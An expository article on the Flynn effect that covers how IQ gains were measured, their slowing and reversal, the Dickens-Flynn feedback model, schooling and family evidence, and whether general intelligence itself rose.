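# The Flynn effect in arguments about intelligence malleability and superintelligence

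## What James Flynn found, and how scores have moved since

The Flynn effect is the rise in average intelligence-test performance from one generation to the next. Scores rose by about three IQ points a decade through much of the twentieth century, and the rise appeared in nearly every country with good enough records. It is named after James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, who in the 1980s compiled results that test publishers and conscript armies had been gathering for decades. Since the 1990s the rise has slowed in many places. In a few, scores have fallen, which researchers call a reverse Flynn effect.

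The large rise in measured intelligence over a century seems to show that intelligence is malleable, meaning that a change of environment can move it a long way. This raises the question of how much further it could rise, and whether better environments, genetic selection or some other enhancement could bring human beings to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Any answer has to start with what the tests measured, because an IQ score is not an amount of something the way a height is.

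### How an IQ score hides a rise

An IQ score compares a person's test result with other people's. The publisher of a test gives it to a large sample meant to represent the population, then sets the sample's average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, or WISC, has five verbal subtests, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, and five "performance" subtests, such as copying a design with patterned blocks. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* explains that the tester adds up the results and looks up where the total falls among children of the same age.

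Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without prior knowledge (such as finding the next number in a series), from crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge already acquired (as in a vocabulary test). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor that accounts for those correlations. Heritability is the share of the differences within one population, in its present range of environments, that is associated with genetic differences. It describes people living at the same time and doesn't measure how much of the gap between generations is genetic.

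Every decade or two the publisher brings out a new edition, tests a new sample, and sets that sample's average to 100 again. This is called renorming, and it hides any rise in performance. Even if children now answer more questions correctly than their parents did, the published average is still 100.

The gain becomes visible when the same people take both the old and new editions of a test. Flynn's example uses the WISC, with norms from 1947 and 1948, and its revision, the WISC-R, with norms from 1972. A group that averaged 100 on the newer test averaged 108 on the older one. Because the same children took both tests, the 8-point difference must come from the samples they were compared with. An average child of 1972 would have scored 8 points above the average of the late 1940s, a gain of roughly 3 points a decade over 25 years.

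### Flynn's two methods

Researchers had reported rising scores before Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) traces these reports back to the 1930s and 1940s, when researchers mostly attributed the gains to sampling error or statistical artefacts. In *Searching for Justice* (1999), Flynn says he came upon the gains by accident while searching test manuals for evidence that the US armed forces' mental tests agreed with ordinary IQ tests. He found none, but every manual had a table comparing the new edition with the previous one, and in every table the group that took both had scored higher on the old one.

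The *Harvard Educational Review* found this evidence fragmentary, so Flynn looked for every study in which the same people had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests (the Stanford-Binet is the other long-established American IQ test). His 1984 paper drew on 73 studies with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. It covered only White Americans, who had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. The rate was fairly steady over the period and similar at all ages.

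Comparisons between editions of a test can mislead, because a new edition changes some of the questions as well as the norms, and a publisher can draw a poor sample. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist and the leading defender of g, told Flynn what evidence would persuade him. He wanted studies comparing raw scores on an unaltered test taken by whole cohorts, such as all the young men called up for the draft. The test takers had to be old enough to have reached their peak, in case the young were merely maturing sooner. He also wanted tests with little cultural content, above all Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test taker picks the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Jensen expected no gains on such tests, and Flynn expected almost none.

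Flynn's second method, comparing successive cohorts on the same test, meets most of these requirements, and several armies had the data. He asked for results from every nation with military testing or a testing organisation. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, he calls the Dutch figures, which arrived by post in November 1984, "a bombshell".

His 1987 study covered 14 nations. The best data on Raven's and similar tests came from the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Norway, whose military samples included nearly all young adults in each cohort and ran from 1952 to 1982. The Netherlands, Belgium and Israel gained between 18 and 20 points in a generation. Norway gained at a similar rate until 1968, then slowed to 7.5 points a generation. The four series combined show a rise of about 6 points a decade, double the American rate on the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests. The largest gains anywhere were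 on the kind of test where both men had expected scores to stay the same.

A British series covers a longer period but is less reliable. John Raven had results for people aged 25 to 65 in 1942 and again in 1992, and plotted them by year of birth, back to 1877. On that plot, about 90 per cent of the 1877 cohort score below the level that 95 per cent of the 1967 cohort reached, which equals an IQ of 75 on the later norms. Flynn warned that the method overstates the gain, since the oldest cohort was 65 when tested and performance on Raven's declines in old age. The samples were also weaker than the armies'. Even so, he thought it hard to defend putting the share of the 1877 cohort below that level at less than 70 per cent. He took such an extreme result as a reason to doubt the tests, since nobody believes that most late Victorians could not follow the rules of cricket.

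Gains also differed by type of test, so "three points a decade" is an average over very different rates. Flynn put the gains per generation at about 18 points on Raven's, 9 on purely verbal tests, and little or nothing on the Wechsler subtests for arithmetic, general information and (in English-speaking countries) vocabulary. Scores on Similarities, a Wechsler subtest that asks what two things have in common, rose by perhaps 20 points.

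### A century of gains, at uneven speed

The broadest evidence comes from Pietschnig and Voracek's meta-analysis, which pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ, the combined score on a battery of subtests, rose by 0.28 points a year, or about two standard deviations over the whole period. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year and crystallized scores by 0.21.

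Projecting 0.28 points a year forward would add another 28 points by the end of the next hundred years. But there was never a steady rate to project. Pietschnig and Voracek fitted lines that could bend wherever the data called for it, and these are the slopes they got, converted here to points per decade:

| Fluid tests | Gain per decade | Crystallized tests | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 9.3 | 1912–1937 | 2.6 |
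| 1935–1938 | 5.8 | 1937–1948 | 0.4 |
| 1938–1952 | 2.0 | 1948–1962 | 3.6 |
| 1952–1985 | 4.3 | 1962–1987 | 3.0 |
| 1985–2013 | 2.2 | 1987–2011 | 0.4 |

Gains in fluid and crystallized intelligence both slowed around the Second World War and recovered after it. They slowed again from the mid-1980s, when fluid gains dropped by about half and crystallized gains nearly stopped. Full-scale gains slowed earlier and less sharply, from 3.0 points a decade to 2.3 after the mid-1970s.

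Gains in particular countries can differ from the average over 31 countries. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* (Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann, 2010) examined two German vocabulary tests whose old and new scores are directly comparable because the tests were never renormed. On the first, used in 960 samples from Austria, Germany and Switzerland between 1971 and 2007, scores rose by 3.7 points a decade, a substantial crystallized gain. Scores on the second, which covers only 1995 to 2006, rose at nearly the same rate, but after adjustment for participants' age the rise fell to 2 points a decade and was no longer statistically significant. The German-speaking rise looks solid over the whole period but much less certain for its last ten years.

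The choice between Flynn's two methods also matters. *To g or Not to g?* used records of 1,187 American children who took one of three WISC editions between 1957 and 1999. Both methods showed a clear rise. Performance IQ gained more than verbal IQ when the researchers compared editions, which is the familiar pattern, but verbal IQ gained modestly more when they compared birth cohorts. Small differences between the gains on two types of test probably don't mean much unless both methods show them.

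### Where the rise stopped

Denmark has one of the clearest reversals. Teasdale and Owen (2005) found that Danish performance peaked in the late 1990s and within a few years had declined "moderately to pre-1991 levels". The Danish draft board's test has hardly changed since 1957, according to Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. It has 78 items, covering letter matrices, verbal analogies, number series and geometric figures, and offers 100 response options so that guessing gains little. Before 1998 fewer than one man in ten got more than 85 per cent of the items right, so scores still had room to rise. The test moved from paper to computer only in 2010 and 2011. These details make it unlikely that the test itself produced the decline, though they don't rule out a drift in the skills its items call on.

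Scores in Finland began to fall at about the same time. In 2013 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that Finnish conscripts' scores had risen from 1988 to 1997 and then fallen by about two points a decade until 2009. Scores declined on all the subtests, which cover words, arithmetic and shapes.

In Norway, the gains that Flynn had seen slowing after 1968 stopped and then reversed, and men born after the mid-1970s scored lower than those born shortly before. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same decline between brothers, which points to an environmental cause. The Norwegian test has more problems than the Danish one. Its arithmetic part became multiple-choice in the 1990s, the same decade the gains ended. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that its matrices part measures poorly at the upper end and may have a ceiling, though a ceiling would only hide further gains and couldn't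 cause the decline. They also advise outsiders to read the trends with caution, because the Nordic armies publish so little about their tests for reasons of secrecy.

The American evidence is more mixed. The newest data come from the WAIS-5, the 2024 edition of the Wechsler test for adults, and use the first of Flynn's methods. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, used two studies from the test's manual. In one, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the WAIS-5 and the latest WISC. In such studies, half the group takes each test first, so that practice favours neither. Both studies showed a gain of 1.2 points a decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for the previous pair of adult editions.

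The two adult tests correlated at 0.92, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points a decade either way for a group of 186, before counting any error in the norms. That is precise enough to distinguish the slow rise of 1.2 points a decade from the traditional 3. The teenage study had a margin of about 1.5 points, so it could not have supported the conclusion alone, and neither study covers anyone under 16. The pandemic also falls between the old norms and the new, so the rate may not have been constant over the whole period.

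The rate of increase matters in American death penalty cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, a diagnosis that depends partly on an IQ of around 70. The field's professional association advises subtracting 0.3 points from a full-scale score for every year since the test's norms were set. If the true rate is now 1.2 points a decade, that correction subtracts 2.5 times as much as it should.

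### Some abilities fell while others rose

Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) found declines in the United States using a very different sample, nearly 400,000 adults who took tests online between 2006 and 2018. Later participants did worse on verbal reasoning, matrix reasoning, and letter and number series, but better on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who volunteers for an online test may have changed over those twelve years. But such a change would more naturally have moved all the scores in the same direction, which didn't happen.

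Trends also differ by age and ability, so a national average change near zero could hide gains in some groups and losses in others. Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Platt and colleagues of more than 10,000 American adolescents who took a matrices test. Scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with an IQ above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. They also rose among thirteen-year-olds and fell among eighteen-year-olds.

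Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, found a similar split in Austria, among 204 military pilots and air traffic controllers. Scores on all twelve subtests rose from 1992 to 2007. Only three subtests continued to 2016, and over that longer span verbal fluency gained 3.2 points a decade while verbal analogies lost 3.0. The sample is a poor guide to the Austrian population because everyone in it had passed a selection process that included cognitive ability. One subtest, verbal arithmetic, rose almost 24 points a decade, which looks more like a change in who applied or got in than a change in Austrians generally.

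School results are a separate record from IQ scores, although press reports often merge the two. PISA, the OECD's international survey of fifteen-year-olds, tests reading, mathematics and science, which are close to the content on which IQ gains were always smallest. During the last two decades of Flynn's 1984 series, American IQ scores rose while average scores on the SAT, the college admissions test, fell. Pietschnig and Voracek note that this may be partly because a broader range of students had begun to take the SAT. That explanation doesn't apply to PISA, which samples pupils whether or not they plan to go to university, so a fall in the PISA average can be real and worrying. It is a reverse Flynn effect only if the same cohorts also do worse on an intelligence test.

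## How environments can change a highly heritable trait

Average IQ scores rose by roughly 30 points over the twentieth century. Yet twin and adoption studies kept showing that most of the variation in adult IQ is associated with genetic differences. If environment matters so little, it is hard to see how it could have raised the average so much.

Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, start from a heritability of 75 per cent, the figure Jensen had used. That leaves 25 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for the environment. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the environmental standard deviation is 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. A rise of 30 points therefore seems to require the environment to improve by four of these standard deviations. The average person at the end of the century would have to live in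 conditions that only about one person in 30,000 enjoyed at the start.

Jensen made this kind of calculation in 1973 about the 15-point gap between White and Black Americans. To explain the gap by environment alone, the two groups' average environments had to differ by two standard deviations, which he found implausible. Flynn then applied the same arithmetic to the gains between generations. It implied that the present generation's average environment was better than 99.9 per cent of the previous generation's environments, which nobody believed. But the gains had come too fast to be genetic, so something had to be wrong with the arithmetic.

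The 7.5 points do not limit how much the environment can change scores, because they reflect only the differences in environment among people living at the same time. An influence that reaches everyone equally adds nothing to those differences, however strong it is. Suppose a country gives every child seven years of school, and a generation later gives every child nine. The two extra years could explain the whole gap in scores between the generations, even though length of schooling explains none of the variation within either one.

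The other mistake is to overlook that genes can affect a trait by shaping a person's environment. A child whose genes make reading easy will probably read more, choose friends who read and end up in a harder class. Identical twins raised apart will tend to do this in both homes. Researchers who compare them will count the resulting similarity as genetic, though much of it came through books and teachers.

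### The Dickens-Flynn model

The economist William Dickens turned this second point into a mathematical model, which he and Flynn published in 2001. They use basketball as an analogy. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, enjoys the game more and practises more, and so improves further. The child then makes the school team and gets professional coaching. A modest genetic advantage becomes a large difference in skill, mostly through practice and coaching.

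An environmental advantage can start the same cycle, but it is less likely to last. In *What is g?*, Dickens (2007) gives the example of a child whose next-door neighbour is a basketball fanatic. If the neighbour moves away, the cycle starts to reverse. Genes stay for life, so the feedback can fully amplify their effects.

Dickens (2008), in *What is g?*, a lecture on the same work, writes the process as two equations (the time subscripts in the first are added here):

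M_t = aG + bE_t

E_t = cM_(t−1) + e_t

M is measured ability, G is genetic endowment and E is the quality of a person's environment. In the first equation, ability depends on both G and E. In the second, environment depends on ability in the previous round and on e, which covers everything else that affects the environment, including luck. The constants a, b and c set the strength of each link. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that each extra point of ability in one round adds b × c points in the next.

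Suppose, for illustration, that b × c is 0.5 and that a lasting improvement directly adds 1 point to a person's ability. The next round adds half a point, the one after that a quarter, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points. If the improvement lasts for only one round, the person gains 1 point, keeps half of it in the next round and a quarter in the one after that, and eventually returns to the starting level. Dickens uses this mechanism to explain why preschool programmes produce large gains that mostly disappear within a few years after the programme ends.

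The same feedback can produce a heritability of 75 per cent even when genes and environments start out equally powerful. Suppose a typical genetic difference and a typical piece of luck have the same direct effect on ability, and the luck is new in every round. Feedback doubles the effect of the genetic difference because it pushes the same way each time. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation they produce grows by only about 15 per cent. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the ratio of genetic to environmental variance is 4 to 1.33, and genes account for three quarters of the total.

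So far the model covers one person, but other people are a large part of anyone's environment. When the average player learns to pass with either hand, everyone who wants to compete has to learn it too, which raises the average again. Flynn and Dickens call this the social multiplier. In the model it depends on P, which *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)* (Dickens, 2009) describes as the average IQ in a person's environment.

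Suppose that each point on the population's average adds 0.3 points to everyone's ability in the next round, on top of the 0.5 from a person's own ability. A lasting change that directly adds 1 point to everyone's ability now leads to a further gain of 0.8 points, then 0.64, and so on, for a total approaching 1/(1 − 0.5 − 0.3) = 5 points. A 30-point rise therefore requires a direct push of only 6 points, which is less than one environmental standard deviation in the original puzzle. The same push to a single person would still raise that person's ability by only 12 points, because the people around them have not changed.

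Flynn and Dickens conclude that plausible initial changes could produce gains of 20 points in one generation. But as long as the two feedbacks add up to less than 1, a single improvement produces a gain that levels off. Scores keep rising only if there are further improvements, and they fall if the old ones go away.

### Objections to the model

Critics argued that if ability and environment amplify each other, the spread of IQ scores should have widened as the average rose, but it hasn't changed much. In the example above, a uniform push raises everyone's score by the same 5 points, so the spread stays the same. The spread widens only if the feedback gets stronger, for instance if schools begin to sort children more sharply by ability. Dickens and Flynn replied that the correlation between IQ and environment had not grown much over time, so their model did not require a wider spread.

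Another objection is that ability carries over from one year to the next without help from the environment. Adding this persistence can make the model unstable. In the example, a carry-over of 0.2 would bring the total feedback to 1, and the average would never settle. Dickens and Flynn answered that the evidence shows too little persistence to cause this instability. Their answer is fair if the numbers are right, but the model's behaviour still depends heavily on quantities that are hard to measure.

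Michael Mingroni, who favoured a genetic explanation of the gains, called the social multiplier vague and circular because it has average IQ causing individual IQ, which in turn causes average IQ. Dickens replied that scientists in many fields routinely estimate systems in which two things cause each other. He also pointed to research on social networks, much of which finds that other people affect an individual's achievement. That research makes a multiplier likely, but it doesn't show that the multiplier is large enough to explain the Flynn effect.

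Mingroni also complained that the model does not predict whether IQ will rise or fall. Dickens agreed, and said that the direction depends on what starts the process. The model is an answer to Jensen's arithmetic because it shows how a highly heritable trait could change a great deal in a generation, but it does not identify which environmental change caused the rise in IQ.

### How much schooling adds

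The best direct evidence that environments can raise IQ comes from schooling. People with higher IQs stay in school longer, so a simple correlation can't show that school raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants from studies designed to address this problem. They found gains of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of schooling.

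The size of the gain depends on the method, as Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, set out:

| What researchers compared | Gain per year of schooling | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points | 10 |
| People before and after a reform that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 points | 48 |
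| Adults with more and less education, adjusted for an earlier IQ test | 1.2 points | 63 |

The largest estimate comes from children who were still at school, and nearly half of its results come from tests of subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The estimate from reforms is a better guide to lasting effects. In one of those reforms, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, essentially at random, as *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes. Researchers used draft-board scores for more than 100,000 young men to compare those who had to stay on with those who could still leave, and found that each extra year added 3.7 points.

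The lowest estimate is probably still too high. A test at age 10 is an imperfect measure of ability at 18, so adjusting for it removes only part of the advantage that got people into university. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this, and for the coarse scoring of the adult test, in data on British people born in 1970. The effect of higher education dropped to 0.4 points a year. The correction doesn't apply to the school-entry and reform studies, which don't rely on an earlier test.

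Schooling also seems to improve cognitive test results regardless of genetic differences. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and predicted each child's cognitive ability with a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic influences. More schooling and higher polygenic scores were both associated with better test results, but the effect of schooling did not depend on a child's polygenic score.

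If each extra year of school adds 2 IQ points, however, a 30-point rise would take 15 extra years. Five more years would add 10 points. A social multiplier could raise that figure, because whole generations stayed in school longer, but researchers can't estimate its size from these studies. Stuart Ritchie told Education Week (2018) that schooling was plausibly "one mechanism" of the Flynn effect.

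Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that education improves every broad kind of ability, including reasoning. But the uneven gains across tests also count against schooling as the main cause, since arithmetic scores should not have lagged so far behind matrices scores if it were.

This evidence is also in some tension with the Dickens-Flynn model. In the model, the effect of a temporary environmental influence should fade after the influence ends, but the benefits of schooling were still present in people in their seventies and eighties. The two are consistent if extra schooling leads to jobs and social circles that remain mentally demanding, which seems likely but is a further assumption.

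### Nutrition, families, familiarity and habits of thought

Better nutrition and health should have helped the poorest children most, and early Norwegian data fit this well. *The Flynn Effect in Families (2014)* compares conscripts by the number of children in their family. Between men born in 1938–1940 and men born in 1950–1952, after the hardships of the 1930s and the German occupation, the average score rose by about 4 points for only children and about 7 points for men from families with six or more children. In Denmark and Spain, too, the gains came mainly from the disappearance of low scores.

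In many other countries, though, scores rose about equally at all levels. Better nutrition should also have made people taller, but Dickens notes that Americans stopped getting taller around 1952 while their IQ scores kept rising. In Norway, height increased mostly among tall people, while IQ increased mostly among low scorers. Better food and less disease probably explain a good part of the gains before 1950 and much less of the later gains. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* includes lead and infections among the proposed causes, and these are also more plausible where exposure changed a lot.

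Children from large families tend to score lower, so a shift towards smaller families could raise the average. In Norway this shift accounted for about 20 per cent of the rise in scores up to the early 1950s, and for almost none of it after that. Scores also rose among families of every size, by 6 to 10 points between the pre-war cohorts and the peak in the 1970s, which the shift cannot explain.

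Mingroni attributed the rise in IQ to outbreeding. When people stop marrying relatives or neighbours from the same village, their children inherit fewer matching pairs of harmful gene variants, and a trait such as IQ may improve. Dickens thought Mingroni's best argument was that height, head size, short-sightedness and autism had all increased along with IQ, which suggests a common cause. But these traits have not risen at the same rate, and more frequent diagnosis could explain the rise in autism. Dickens also argued that the likely effect of outbreeding on IQ is far too small to explain the rise.

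If familiarity with tests were the cause, scores should rise quickly when testing becomes common and then level off. Familiarity could account for a few points early in the twentieth century, but it doesn't explain well why gains lasted several decades. It explains the recent falls in countries such as Denmark and Norway even less well, since people there have hardly become less used to tests.

Flynn later argued that people had put on "scientific spectacles". A child in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The testers wanted to hear that both are mammals, but the child, who knew plenty about the animals, saw no point in classifying them. Formal schooling, technical jobs and smaller families in which parents took children's questions seriously taught later generations to sort things into abstract categories and reason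 about hypothetical cases.

Flynn's explanation accounts for the uneven gains better than the other explanations do, because the tests that gained most, Similarities and Raven's matrices, depend most on abstract classification. But Flynn already knew the pattern when he proposed the explanation, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The steady rise on a German vocabulary test fits less well. The Nordic countries also did not become less scientific in the 1990s, so the falls in scores there must have another cause.

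### The evidence from brothers

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, asked whether a whole class of explanations could be right, without first choosing a particular cause. They had draft-board scores for the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, and government registers that identified brothers.

Full brothers get a random draw from the same parents' genes, so a younger brother has no better or worse genes, on average, than an older one. If scores fell because less able parents were having more children, the makeup of the population would change from year to year, but brothers in the same family would show no such trend. Immigration can't explain a trend between brothers either, because it adds new families without changing the difference between brothers in existing ones. Nor can outbreeding, because the parents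 are just as closely related when they have the younger brother as when they had the older one.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg used first-born sons in each birth year to measure the trend in IQ scores across families. Scores rose from the men born in 1962 to those born in 1975, and then fell. They then looked for the same trend between brothers, allowing for the fact that younger brothers usually score slightly lower. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, reports that the simplest comparison between brothers showed the rise, the turning point and the fall, but the fall was much smaller than across families.

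A second analysis used families whose first two children were boys. It adjusted for three things: brothers of very high or low scorers tend to score closer to average, the gap between older and younger brothers can change over time, and more men had no score in later years. The men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the recorded averages understated the fall. After these adjustments, the trend within families matched the trend across families. The full match depends on the adjustments being correct, but the shift from rising to falling scores appears without them.

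Earlier work on Norwegian brothers found much the same, as *The Flynn Effect in Families* reports. These are the trends converted to IQ points per decade:

| Birth years | All conscripts | Between brothers |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1956 | +3.2 | +2.6 |
| 1960–1965 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1976–1983 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

This is strong evidence against a genetic cause in Norway, for both the rise and the fall. Dutton and Lynn had suggested that the Finnish decline happened because less able people were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that less able Norwegian men were having fewer. Finland could differ from Norway, but this result makes Dutton and Lynn's explanation much less likely.

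American evidence suggests that the close match between brothers and the wider population may not hold everywhere. In *It Runs in the Family*, Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues (2023) found that children did better in mathematics and reading when their family's first child had been born later, and that these differences between families were larger than the usual Flynn effect. Mothers who have their first child later also tend to be better educated, which may explain part of the result, and scores in school subjects are not the same as IQ scores.

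The Norwegian study also doesn't identify the environmental cause. Schools, leisure, work and computer use all changed, and any of these could affect a younger brother differently from an older one, as could the test itself. Wahlkrantz and Melin cite research that links the Norwegian decline to dated vocabulary questions and to young people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. A younger brother who doesn't know a word that has gone out of use will lose a point even if he reasons as well as his older brother did, and comparing their scores can't show whether he lost it because of weaker reasoning or an outdated question.

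## Whether general intelligence rose along with the scores

Scores can fall because a question is dated, or rise because a puzzle format has become familiar, without any change in how well people reason. It therefore helps to separate three claims. The first is that scores rose, which the records establish. The second is that some real abilities rose, so that people born in 1970 were better at finding the rule in an abstract pattern than people born in 1930. The third and strongest is that g rose, which should have made people better at nearly every kind of mental task, including those that nobody tested. People could have become much better at abstract puzzles without any rise in g.

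### Did the tests closest to g gain the most?

Some subtests reflect g more strongly than others. A subtest with a g-loading of 0.8 follows g closely, while one with a loading of 0.4 mostly measures something else. If g rose by one standard deviation and nothing else changed, scores on the first would rise by 0.8 standard deviations and scores on the second by 0.4.

Arthur Jensen devised a check for this pattern, the method of correlated vectors. The researcher correlates the g-loadings of the subtests in a battery with the gains on those subtests. A positive correlation means that the more g-loaded subtests tended to gain more.

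IQ gains have mostly not been larger on the subtests that best measure general intelligence (g). In *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier found small to modest negative correlations between gains and g loadings in two Dutch test batteries. Their later paper, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), pooled every study they could find with at least seven subtests, for a total of 11 data points from five papers and 16,663 people. The overall correlation was −0.38, so gains tended to be smaller on the more g-loaded subtests. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) took this as a sign that the gains are largely environmental, because the most g-loaded subtests also tend to be the most heritable. A few studies have conflicting results, including one from 2001 in which Roberto Colom and colleagues found larger gains on the more g-loaded tests.

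But a negative correlation is compatible with a large rise in g. Suppose that g rises by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, while people also get better at some specific skills (all gains here are in standard deviations):

| g-loading of subtest | Gain from g | Gain from specific skill | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
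| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The correlation between loadings and total gains is −1, even though g accounts for most of the total gain. The method measures only which subtests gained more than others, not how much they all gained together. It can also give a positive correlation without any change in g, as it would if schools drilled the skills that the most g-loaded subtests require.

The method is also imprecise because it correlates values across subtests, and a battery has few of them. In a single study with ten subtests, a correlation of −0.38 has a confidence interval of about −0.8 to +0.3, however many people took the test. Pooling studies reduces this imprecision but doesn't fix the problem shown in the table.

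### When scores from two generations are comparable

A better approach is to ask whether a given score means the same thing in both generations. Measurement invariance is the condition that people of equal underlying ability get equal expected scores whichever generation they belong to. Researchers test it with a model of each subtest:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the model's scale, which here is the earlier generation's average. The loading is the number of points that each additional unit of ability adds. Error covers everything else, including luck and skills specific to this subtest.

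Suppose a subtest has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 2. The average score in the earlier generation is 10, and a person one standard deviation above average in ability should score 12. Puzzle books then make the format familiar, which raises the intercept and the average score to 11, although nobody's ability has changed. A rise in ability of half a standard deviation would have produced the same average, so this subtest alone can't show which happened.

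Comparing several subtests can show that a change in g doesn't fully explain the gains. Suppose two subtests each have a loading of 0.7, measured in standard deviations, and scores rise by 1.0 standard deviations on one and 0.1 on the other. g would have to rise by 1.0/0.7, or 1.43 standard deviations (about 21 IQ points), to produce the larger gain, but only by about 2 points to produce the smaller one. No single change in g can produce both gains, so at least one intercept must have moved.

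Researchers test for invariance in steps. They first check that the same subtests go with the same abilities in both generations (equal structure). Next they force the loadings to be equal, so that an extra unit of ability adds the same number of points to a subtest score in each generation. Then they force the intercepts to be equal and, in the strictest version, the error variances as well. After adding each constraint, they check whether the model fits noticeably worse. A common rule is to reject the stricter model if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, drops by more than 0.01.

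Comparing group averages requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings, but many researchers have tested only the loadings. Wicherts and Dolan show in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* that loadings can match perfectly while one group scores higher than the other at every level of ability.

Changes in individual questions can even make ability appear to decline when it hasn't. Scores on the French version of the Wechsler adult test seemed to fall between 1999 and 2009. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis attributed the fall to questions that had become harder for people of the same ability.

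### The Dutch and Norwegian tests

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this approach to five datasets. Three were Dutch: the Wechsler adult test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two were published Estonian and Danish results, which they reanalysed. They concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". Some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that one generation had the same advantage at every level of ability. A rise in the abilities the tests were meant to measure could not, by itself, explain the gains.

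The Norwegian draft-board data are a harder test of the idea that g rose, because they cover nearly all young men over half a century. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, looked separately at the three parts of the Norwegian test: figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Scores rose until 1993, mainly because men got better at the matrices, and then fell, mainly because they did worse on the other two parts. If g had driven both trends, scores on all three parts should have risen and then fallen together. Nordmo and colleagues attribute both trends to specific abilities and changes in how the test worked, and conclude that neither reflects a change in g.

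This doesn't contradict the comparison of Norwegian brothers, which showed that the cause was environmental. Something in the environment could have weakened young men's vocabulary and arithmetic without affecting g.

The study used three subtests, which is very few for measuring g, so its g is just whatever matrices, words and mathematics have in common. Nordmo and colleagues also describe the test as unchanged, although its mathematics questions became multiple-choice in the 1990s. A new answer format can shift an intercept without any change in ability.

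### Why a failed test does not mean that g stood still

The blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, reports that the Norwegian models fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal. Cremieux concludes that the population's intelligence has hardly changed, beyond what demographic shifts would predict. The failed test doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

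The failed test rules out only the explanation that a change in g produced all the score gains. The gains of 1.0 and 0.1 standard deviations on the two subtests are still consistent with different changes in g. If the smaller gain came from ability alone, g rose by about 2 points, and something else, such as familiarity, added the rest of the larger gain. If the larger gain came from ability alone, g rose by about 21 points, and something else, such as dated questions, lowered scores on the other subtest. If other factors affected scores on both subtests, g could have risen by some other amount, stayed the same or fallen.

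Researchers often deal with this by letting the intercepts of the suspect subtests vary and estimating the change in ability from the others, an approach called partial invariance. The estimate depends on which subtests they trust. In the two-subtest example, it is 2 points with one choice and 21 with the other.

If Norwegian g had risen as fast as the matrices scores, something would have had to hold down both the word and mathematics scores for decades. Dated vocabulary might explain the word scores, but not the mathematics scores. The Norwegian data therefore suggest that g changed little, though they can't show that the change was zero.

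### An estimate of the rise in g

Evan Giangrande and colleagues also estimated the change in g in *To g or Not to g?*, their comparison of American children across three WISC editions. They analysed 11 subtests taken between the ages of 7 and 15. In their first model, every gain had to come through a single general factor, and that factor rose by 3.10 points a decade.

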